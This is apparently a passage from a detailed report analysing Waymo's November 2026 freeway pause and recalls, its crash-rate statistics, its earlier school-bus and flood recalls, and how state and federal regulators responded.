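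Longer journeys also reduce the number of trips the fleet can make. If a half-hour freeway trip took an hour on surface streets, the car would be unavailable to other passengers for an extra 30 minutes. If such trips had taken up a tenth of the fleet's working time, serving them all without freeways would require about 10% more car time. But some passengers would take a taxi with a human driver instead, and Waymo would lose their fares.

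### Why Waymo stopped everywhere

Waymo gave the extent of the pause in an emailed statement but did not explain why it extended the pause beyond California. The most obvious explanation is that the cars in Phoenix run the same kind of software as the cars in Burlingame, and road crews close lanes in Arizona too. Waymo had direct evidence of the problem in Arizona from its six ramp incursions in Phoenix in April.

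The 9 November incursions, two days before the pause, may also have influenced the decision. If they happened outside California, pausing only there would have left the cars running where they had most recently failed.

The recall gave Waymo another reason to pause freeway rides nationally. It could not easily have told the federal regulator that its cars had a safety defect with no repair while selling freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas. Waymo may already have expected to file the recall when it stopped the rides.

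### Recall 26E086: closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed both recalls on Thursday 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company said they would "strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates" closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. It also called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record.

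Recall 26E086 covers a defect in which the software fails to recognise and avoid a closed freeway lane, so the car may enter the lane and keep driving in it. In its public statement, Waymo said this happened in unusual circumstances. That may be true if its cars passed thousands of closures in October and early November, but Waymo did not say how many they passed.

The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Rivers writes that this appears to be the entire fleet. The Machine Record mentions a report that put the number at 3,871. That is NHTSA's figure for the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, so someone most likely carried it over from the older filing.

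The November recall covered 617 more vehicles than the June recall. If every vehicle in the June recall was still in service, those 617 would be the Ojai vans plus any fifth-generation cars that the June recall had left out. Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service in August. If Waymo had retired some of the older cars, the November recall could include more than 617 vans.

In June, Waymo recalled only systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. If Rivers is right that the new recall covers the whole fleet, it includes cars in cities where Waymo had never offered freeway rides. Those cars could not have entered a closed freeway lane in normal service, but they would need the repair before Waymo could add freeways there.

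From 11 November, Waymo's freeway pause outside California was a business decision that the company could reverse at any time. On 19 November, it also became the interim remedy for a defect Waymo had reported to the federal government.

If Waymo met the five-working-day deadline for reporting a defect, it decided on the recall on 12 November or later, after the DMV had acted.

Waymo moved faster than in the spring, filing this recall 49 days after the first closed-lane event on 1 October, compared with 62 days between the first Phoenix incursion and the June report. However, it had recently issued a recall for nearly the same behavior, so its engineers and safety committees had much less to learn before recognising the pattern.

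The recall may also have strengthened the DMV's position, because an open federal recall is a separate ground for immediate action. If Waymo had challenged the order and persuaded a hearing officer that there was no imminent hazard, the DMV could have restricted the same cars again because of the open recall.

### The manual traffic control recall

The other recall concerns manual traffic control, in which a person's hand signals override the lights and signs. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The article does not give the recall's number or say when or where the collision happened, what the car hit, or whether anyone was hurt.

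According to the summary of Rivers's article, the cars "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals", so the officer had probably told the car to stop. It stopped, lost sight of the officer, and set off again.

A likely explanation is that traffic lights often keep running while an officer directs traffic, so a car may have a green light and an order to stay where it is. A human driver remembers the order when a bus passes in front of the officer, but software that relies mainly on current sensor data may drop it and follow the green light.

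A passing bus could hide the officer long enough for a car to move into the path of the traffic the officer was waving through. A 40-foot bus moving at 10 mph takes about 2.7 seconds to pass a fixed point. A car that set off gently as soon as the bus hid the officer would travel nearly 19 feet in that time, more than its own length.

The car detected the officer and obeyed the signal, but its software did not retain the instruction for long enough. A better gesture detector would therefore not have prevented the collision.

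Remembering the officer indefinitely would cause another problem, because officers leave when the traffic clears or the lights come back on, and a car still waiting for a new signal would block the intersection. The software has to determine whether the officer has left or is just out of sight. If a bus is blocking the view of the officer's last position, that is good evidence that the officer is still there, while a clear view of empty road there suggests that the officer has gone. Waymo has not explained how its update handles this.

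The update was complete on 6 November, 13 days before the recall. This defect, unlike the freeway one, affected the surface streets where Waymo was still carrying passengers, so delaying the update would have left riders exposed in every city.

The date also matters for the freeway recall, because Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November too. If both changes were in the same release, and "completed" means that every car had it, then the three cars that entered coned-off lanes on 9 November were already running the closed-lane update, which would have failed within three days. Waymo has not said whether it was one release, but the shared date makes this more likely.

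### Is it one problem?

Hogan explains the two recalls together, arguing that driving is partly social. People wave each other through, read faces, and improvise when traffic lights fail, and police sometimes replace the normal rules with their own. A driver who has never seen a traffic break still understands that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing does not want to be overtaken, but software may lack this background knowledge.

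This explanation works well for the Interstate 280 incident, where a car had to infer an unwritten rule from the way the police were driving. It partly explains the intersection collision, although that car interpreted the officer's order correctly and then stopped following it. It is much less convincing for the closed lanes, which account for most of the events. Road crews set out cones according to a published manual, and a driver doesn't need to read anyone's intentions to stay out of a coned-off lane.

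Hogan also thought the traffic break would probably not have ended too badly, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, though he still supported the pause. The intersection case is a reason for caution, because a car that is very good at avoiding objects can still hit something if it moves when other people have arranged the traffic assuming it will stay put.

He expects Waymo to solve these cases one recall at a time. That may work for a narrow fault such as failing to retain an officer's signal. But the closed-lane recall came five months after Waymo recalled its cars for entering freeway work zones, which suggests that this approach doesn't always work.

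One of his questions connects the two recalls. He asks what a car should do if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. During the pause, obeying the officer would break the restriction, but refusing could block the road. The best option is probably to stop somewhere safe and ask remote staff for help, though an officer with a queue of traffic may not want to wait.

Neither recall clearly covers the traffic break. The manual-control recall concerns intersections, and Interstate 280 has none. The closed-lane recall might apply, since police had in effect closed every lane, but Waymo's public description doesn't mention moving roadblocks. The DMV's demands also cover emergency vehicles, so a repair that satisfied the federal recall might not be enough for California.

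### How the two pauses compare

| | May pause | November pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 13 work-zone incursions in Phoenix and the Bay Area | Closed-lane events, the traffic break and the DMV's order |
| Who acted first | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | The DMV |
| Start | 19 May | 11 November |
| Public confirmation | Two days later | Six days later |
| Areas affected | Four | Five |
| Recall filed | 24 days after the start | 8 days after the start |
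| Length | 71 days until the first public rides | At least 19 days, and still in force on 30 November |
| Condition for return | Waymo had to identify and address the root causes | The DMV must accept the repair in California; Waymo decides elsewhere |

The largest difference from May is that the state acted first in November, six days after the Burlingame incursions. After the May pause, Waymo could reasonably say, as it did in a statement to Quartz (2026), that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" while it made improvements. If Waymo had reacted within a day in November, as it did in May, its cars would have been off the freeways by 6 November. The traffic-break incident might still have happened that day, but the three incursions on 9 November would not have.

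Waymo may have waited because it had a software update ready on 6 November and expected it to work. That would be understandable after a single unexpected failure, but by then the company had recorded eight closed-lane events since the start of October, all after its June repair.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must now demonstrate "effective corrective actions", a DMV spokesman told the Associated Press. That requires evidence that the repair works, whereas Waymo could meet its own committee's condition in May with a convincing engineering explanation. The DMV's condition is the better test because Waymo judged in June that it had done enough, and its cars later entered closed lanes again.

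### The position at the end of November

On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways until it was confident in how they would behave. The California restriction remained in place. Waymo had not announced a return date for any of the five areas.

The first pause gives a rough idea of how long a repair might take. Waymo began sending out new software 28 days after that pause started, put cars back on freeways after 37 days and resumed public rides after 71. On the same schedule, the November repair would begin to reach cars on 9 December, and public rides would resume on 21 January 2027.

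That schedule is probably optimistic. Waymo now has to cover two generations of driving system and explain why its June repair did not keep the cars out. It would also make sense for the cars to drive on freeways for longer before public rides resume, because the autumn incursions began only after two months of carrying passengers on freeways.

Waymo could resume freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami or Austin while the California DMV was still reviewing the evidence. Outside California, Waymo can decide for itself when to end the pause, as it did in July, because NHTSA does not have to approve a recall repair before the cars use it. Driving in those cities would produce some of the data the DMV wants, but the repaired cars would also pass construction crews there before the DMV had accepted that the repair worked.

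## What Waymo's crash record says about the ban

Waymo has answered its critics with crash statistics. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death. When it filed the November recalls, the company said in a statement quoted by Wilkins that "the data confirms that we're making roads safer".

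*Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts these percentages with the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard". The two are compatible because the DMV acted mainly on one type of mistake on freeways, while Waymo's percentages describe average driving on city streets. The percentages are strong evidence about that driving but provide almost none about freeway work zones.

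### How Waymo calculates the reductions

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has applied to driverless-car companies since 2021. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the areas it serves. Multiplying that rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

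| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, such as when another driver hits a Waymo from behind at a red light. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but a comparison based on crashes would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

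The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its main figures don't adjust for time of day, but Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) does so for 127 million miles and reports 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am. The share of driving done overnight, when human crash rates are much higher, is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, so leaving out the time of day probably understates Waymo's advantage.

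Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which makes its own record look better by comparison. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those probably go unreported too.

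Chance affects the serious-injury estimate most, because there were only three such crashes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected from the human benchmark, that means the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for all injuries gives 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

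Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

### What outside researchers found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. They dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the description of each driverless-car crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the doubtful cases.

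Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own result. It varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

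Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. A crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure, which explains part of the lower injury rate.

The IIHS team assessed the crashes itself but had to rely on Waymo for mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the general driving population. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out that study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS one.

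*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. Its results support the same conclusion, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

In January 2026, before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) answered the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". That answer now looks too sceptical about Waymo on city streets, but it is still right for freeways.

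### How many freeway miles are in the data?

Waymo left freeways out of its human benchmark. It explains on the same page that it has "limited miles on freeways" and plans to compare freeways and other roads separately once it has driven enough, but it gives no mileage figure. When it launched freeway rides in November 2025, it cited millions of freeway miles driven with employees and guests. It then carried paying passengers on freeways for about six of the months the statistics cover.

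It is unclear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. Waymo describes the total as the miles its cars drove without a human driver in five areas, and does not say that it excludes freeways. If freeway miles are included, Waymo is comparing some freeway driving with human driving on surface streets, which are more dangerous. Across 50 urban areas, Waymo found that human drivers had fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. The distortion is probably small, since even ten million freeway miles would be less than 4% of the total.

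Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways, reasoning that driverless Waymos did not use them before 2025. KQED's account of the launch implies that employees were already taking driverless freeway rides by late 2024, but those rides were probably too few to affect the result.

The city results carry over to freeways only in part. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, but about 530 of these were intersection crashes or involved pedestrians or cyclists, and such crashes are rare on freeways. For the remaining types, the reduction was still about two thirds. It was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which are common on congested freeways. Other drivers cause most of these. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

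Waymo would need to drive roughly 33 million freeway miles without a serious-injury crash to conclude with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer of these crashes on freeways than human drivers do. This estimate assumes that serious-injury crashes, like fatal ones, are 2.3 times rarer on freeways. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so they would have about one every 11 million miles on freeways.

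### Incursions do not count as crashes

Waymo's crash count doesn't include a car that drives through a gap in the cones, passes a crew and leaves without hitting anything. The miles that car drives very slightly lower the crash rate. The 13 spring incursions happened during the period Waymo's statistics cover but don't appear in them. The 11 autumn events happened after the data ended in June. Streetsblog SF (2026) pointed out in July that the IIHS study covered only collisions.

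Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out even some crashes. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records omit vehicles that were never touched. If a Waymo crossed the cones and the driver of a construction truck swerved into a barrier to avoid it, Waymo might have to report the crash to NHTSA but would not count it in the comparison. It also would not count a crash in which its car only damaged some cones. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) said it would stop comparing its minor property-damage crashes with those of human drivers, because a change in the federal reporting rules had made the comparison unfair.

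A rare fault also barely changes an average over 271.3 million miles. If every one of the 13 spring incursions had injured someone, Waymo would have had 196 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries is more sensitive, since 13 more serious crashes would have cut that reduction from 95% to about 72%, but it would have changed only after people had been badly hurt.

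Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle most of the challenging situations that human drivers meet. This is a good argument for everyday situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It doesn't work for freeway closures, which make up too little of the driving to affect the overall crash rate.

Waymo itself has treated a driving error as a safety defect when nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's file, the company issued its December 2025 school-bus recall even though it reported no collisions and had considered how often human drivers break the same rule.

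### Zero collisions in 24 incursions

None of the 24 incursions is known to have ended in a collision. The Machine Record notes that Waymo said so about the autumn events. Waymo did not mention collisions in its filings on the spring events, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that there had been none.

That record is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose every incursion has the same chance *p* of ending in a collision, and the incursions are independent. The chance of seeing no collisions in 24 incursions is then (1 − *p*)^24. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

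(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

Having no collisions in 24 incursions is therefore compatible with a collision chance of up to about 12% per incursion. At the autumn rate of 11 incursions in 40 days, the fleet would have about 100 a year, and a 12% chance would mean about a dozen collisions. The real chance may be much lower. At 1%, there would be about one collision a year, but 24 incursions are too few to tell the difference. Waymo would need 299 incursions without a collision to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and collecting that evidence on public roads would put people at risk.

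The calculation also treats the cars as independent, although 12 of the 13 spring incursions happened on two days. If several cars pass the same crew in the same closed lane while the workers happen to be standing well away from it, the cars all get through safely for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one car would.

An extreme version of this correction counts each group of cars as a single trial. The spring incursions happened on three dates. In the autumn, three cars entered a closure on 9 November, and the three at Burlingame were probably among the eight events before that. Waymo has not published the dates of the other events, so the number of autumn groups is uncertain.

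| How the incursions are counted | Trials | Upper limit for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Every car separately | 24 | 12% |
| By group, if the other autumn cars came one at a time | 10 | 26% |
| By group, if they all came on a single day | 6 | 39% |

The best limit lies between the first row and the other two. Cars that pass the same crew several minutes apart may find the workers in different places, so their passes are not identical. The total number of incursions may be higher than 24, because Waymo did not describe every event in the spring. If the undescribed events were also harmless incursions, the limit would be slightly lower.

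This means that Waymo can't use the lack of collisions to show that a collision was unlikely, though it doesn't show that one was likely either.

### How often do people drive into work zones?

Crashes by human drivers in work zones killed around 900 people and injured around 40,000 a year in the early 2020s, according to federal crash data. Most of those killed were in vehicles, not working on the road. Waymo's 24 harmless incursions may seem minor by comparison.

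But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At the national rate per mile, human drivers would have caused about 0.08 work-zone deaths and three or four injuries over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had no work-zone deaths, but human drivers would probably have had none over that distance either. Injuries can't be compared either, because Waymo does not say how many of its 183 injury crashes happened in work zones.

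The fairest comparison would be the share of drivers who enter a closed lane when they pass one, but there appears to be no national figure for this. Police record crashes, and a driver who goes through the cones by mistake and comes out again usually leaves no record. Waymo's incursions are documented because its cars record their own driving.

Waymo's spring rate was one incursion per 29,000 construction zones, which makes Waymo look better because it includes city streets. If human drivers were no better than that, about one car would enter the closed lane each night at a freeway closure that 30,000 cars passed. Road crews would know whether that sounds right. Cameras at a few dozen closures could settle within weeks whether human drivers do better, and either Waymo or the state could pay for them.

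If the cameras showed that people do this just as often, Waymo could reasonably complain that the state was holding it to a stricter standard than other drivers. But its cars' mistakes would still come in clusters, and the DMV's legal test concerns the likelihood of severe injury, regardless of who drives better.

### Reimer's objections

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, gave Sataua two main reasons for caution about Waymo's figures. The first was that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

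Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine different versions of a technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often pool several manufacturers' systems because smaller samples give less certain results. Recent miles also carry the most weight because the fleet is growing fast. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the current total comes from the first half of 2026. The results have also been fairly stable. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% with earlier estimates of 64% for Google's self-driving cars in 2017 and 55% for Waymo in 2024.

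This is a convincing reply for city driving. If new software had regularly made the cars much worse, it should have shown up in the overall rate by now. Reimer's objection still holds for freeway closures, because safety there depends on how the current release behaves, and Waymo changed the relevant software in June and again in November. The statistics also cover very little driving by the sixth-generation Ojai vans, which opened to all riders only in August. Waymo says it tests every new release against its own safety criteria before using it. Those tests are the right place to catch such a fault, but the June repair presumably passed them too.

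Reimer's second objection was to the standard. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but says that for Waymo to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Taken literally, one order of magnitude safer means a tenth of the human crash rate. On city streets, Waymo already meets that threshold for serious-injury crashes, with about one nineteenth of the expected number, but not for crashes causing any injury, with between a fifth and a sixth.

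There is a good case for a higher standard than the human average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog SF called "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unpleasant concept". Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver to test how its cars avoid collisions. The model can't produce a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired.

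The strongest argument against waiting for a much safer car comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose work Waymo cites. RAND's modelling found that putting cars on the road when they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a serious objection to applying Reimer's standard to Waymo's city service. It is a much weaker objection to the freeway ban, which left the city service running and can end as soon as the DMV accepts a repair. RAND's argument also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, and Waymo has not shown that for freeways.

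The ban could itself reduce safety. A passenger in a hurry to reach the airport may now take the freeway with a human driver, who could be tired or distracted. Whether that ride is more dangerous than one in a Waymo depends on Waymo's freeway crash rate, which the company has not published.

Reimer also objected to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff help them when they get stuck. He thinks people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, and that companies should be open about them. Waymo could start by publishing its freeway miles. Reimer's objection doesn't undermine the crash rates, because they measure how the cars perform with remote help.

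## How other US regulators and lawmakers responded

On 6 November 2026, the day a Waymo tried to get around the police on Interstate 280, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether an earlier Waymo repair concerning school buses had worked. The query became public three days later, when Reuters reported it in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Federal investigators were already examining one doubtful Waymo repair when the California DMV acted over another.

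### What NHTSA can do about a failed repair

In a recall query, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for records and reviews how its vehicles have performed since the repair. It can then close the query or begin a more detailed engineering analysis. If the repair fell short, the manufacturer usually files a new or wider recall, often at the agency's request.

Federal law gives NHTSA stronger powers against a company that refuses. The agency can hold a hearing on whether the company has met its duty to repair the defect, order the company to take specific steps, and seek civil penalties. It can also formally find a defect itself and order a recall, which the company can challenge in court.

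An NHTSA query can take months. An unrelated one into failures after a 2019 recall opened on 30 June 2025 and closed 165 days later, according to NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025). At that pace, the school-bus query would end in April 2027. NHTSA can't restrict Waymo's permit as the DMV did, because NHTSA doesn't issue it.

NHTSA also has trouble finding out when a Waymo repair has failed. Its file on the unrelated query lists 63 reports, and reports in such cases are normally complaints from vehicle owners. Waymo's cars have no private owners to file complaints, and the company's mandatory crash reports don't cover violations without a crash. NHTSA began its first school-bus investigation because of media reports.

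None of the federal investigations of Waymo that Claims Journal listed on 23 November concerned the freeway recalls, though NHTSA may have opened one since. The June recall would be an obvious subject. NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging that recall that the new software would detect construction zones and avoid entering them, yet some of the repaired cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. A query into the June recall would usually aim for a further recall, which Waymo has already filed. Its main benefit would be that NHTSA could require Waymo to explain why the June repair had not been enough.

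### The school-bus recall

Waymo unintentionally introduced the school-bus defect in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The company had already designed the cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

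Waymo gave this explanation in the recall report it filed with NHTSA that December. It had widely deployed the release in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued.

On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo going around a school bus while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation".

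Officials in Austin were still dissatisfied. The school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when students commonly board and leave buses. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

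Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it was updating the software. Waymo took 12 days to install the update, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. The delay can't explain a further violation that CBT News dates to 1 December.

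Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," the company said (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 police citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November.

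### Did the school-bus repair fail?

NHTSA closed its first investigation when it opened the recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the repair. The agency will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The finding is hard to interpret because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). When the agency stopped counting matters just as much. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair. If 60% of the incidents came after the repair and NHTSA counted until the day it opened the query, the period after the repair lasted about 50 weeks and the weekly rate fell by nearly three quarters. If NHTSA counted only until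 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers to its questions were due, the two periods were about equally long and the same 60% would mean the rate rose by half.

Even a large fall in violations would not explain why some continued. Waymo may have corrected the fault described in its recall, in which a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus moved off too soon, while other faults caused the later violations. For example, a car could fail to recognise the bus or misjudge whether the law required it to stop on that road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) was broad enough to cover such cases because it concerned how the cars behaved around stopped school buses in general.

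Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record each violation and an authority has to pursue it. Most schools also close for much of the summer. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, while the district documented 19 violations. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents. However, a district without good video would miss some.

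Some of the school buses' security videos also show human drivers passing alongside the Waymos. Comparing the Waymos with human drivers helps in judging how dangerous the cars are overall, but not in judging whether the repair worked.

Waymo's refusal to stop driving near schools at certain times is harder to defend. The restriction would have covered a few hours on school days, and the company could have lifted it after a few weeks without violations. The following May, it accepted a much more expensive restriction on freeways.

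### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 driving systems of both generations.

Those limits, like a list of planned road closures, work only if Waymo knows where the water is before a car reaches it. The final repair was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

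### One pattern or separate faults?

| Recall | What the cars did | How Waymo responded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Moved off while a bus still had its stop arm out | New software | Violations continued |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but drove into it | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo was still developing the final repair in mid-May |
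| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | Drove past closure signs and between cones | Better closure information, then a freeway pause and new software | More incursions in May, and again from October |

Waymo may have a pattern of releasing repairs before it has shown that they work. Philip Koopman made a similar argument in June, when he called the work-zone recall a third strike for Waymo's quick fixes. The freeway case is the strongest evidence, because cars entered closed lanes after both the April measures and the June software. The school-bus case also fits the pattern if the later violations came from the original fault, which NHTSA has not yet determined. The flood case does not fit well, because Waymo admitted that it had no final repair and kept cars away from the hazard.

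Waymo tested the school-bus software before releasing it, but the weakness was probably in what the tests covered. Engineers can recreate known incidents and confirm that the new software handles them, but this is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next bus or closure, which will look different.

In the flood, school-bus and work-zone incidents, Waymo's software could detect a danger and still respond wrongly. The car in the flood had detected the water. The school-bus cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, then gave more weight to getting out of its way. According to Waymo, some of the cars that entered work zones in May gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. This pattern doesn't mean one piece of code was responsible, and it doesn't explain the cars that never recognised a closure. But it suggests that Waymo should look for similar errors in how its cars rank competing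 goals, instead of waiting for each one to appear on the road.

Waymo can install an incomplete fix within days, and it can still prevent some violations, so Waymo should not hold back every repair until it has proof. The risk comes from letting cars return to the same situation without restrictions before there is good evidence that the fix works.

### Arizona, Florida and Texas

California could require this evidence before freeway rides resumed there. It is unclear whether officials in Arizona, Florida or Texas asked Waymo to extend its pause to their states, or would have ordered a pause themselves.

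Arizona relies mainly on companies' own assurances. A company certifies to the state that its driverless cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and gives the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The company doesn't need separate approval for freeways. The state can still intervene after a serious event, as it did in March 2018, when Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

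Florida regulates automated cars more lightly. Since 2019 its law has allowed fully automated cars to operate without a person inside, and it bars local governments from setting their own requirements for them.

Texas's rules have moved closer to California's. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before they operate driverless cars commercially, and lets the department suspend or restrict that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Cities have had no power to regulate the cars since 2017, which helps explain why Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep away from its buses.

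Arizona and Florida have no procedure like California's for deciding when freeway rides can resume, so Waymo can restart them there unless state officials intervene.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, could reduce these differences. It would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles, override state laws on them and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it.

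A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce voted 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026 to send the bill to the full committee (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) mistakenly attributed the vote to the full committee. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law.

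Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argues that automated vehicles will save lives by reducing human error. Supporters of national rules also have a good practical argument: Waymo's cars run much the same software everywhere, so it makes little sense for each state to investigate the same fault separately.

If the bill took away California's power to restrict a permit without giving NHTSA a similar power, no regulator could stop freeway rides as quickly as the DMV did. Whether the bill would do this depends on its final wording. States normally decide who may drive on their roads, while the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles. A freeway ban based on how software interprets a line of cones does not fit clearly into either role.

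### Other federal proposals

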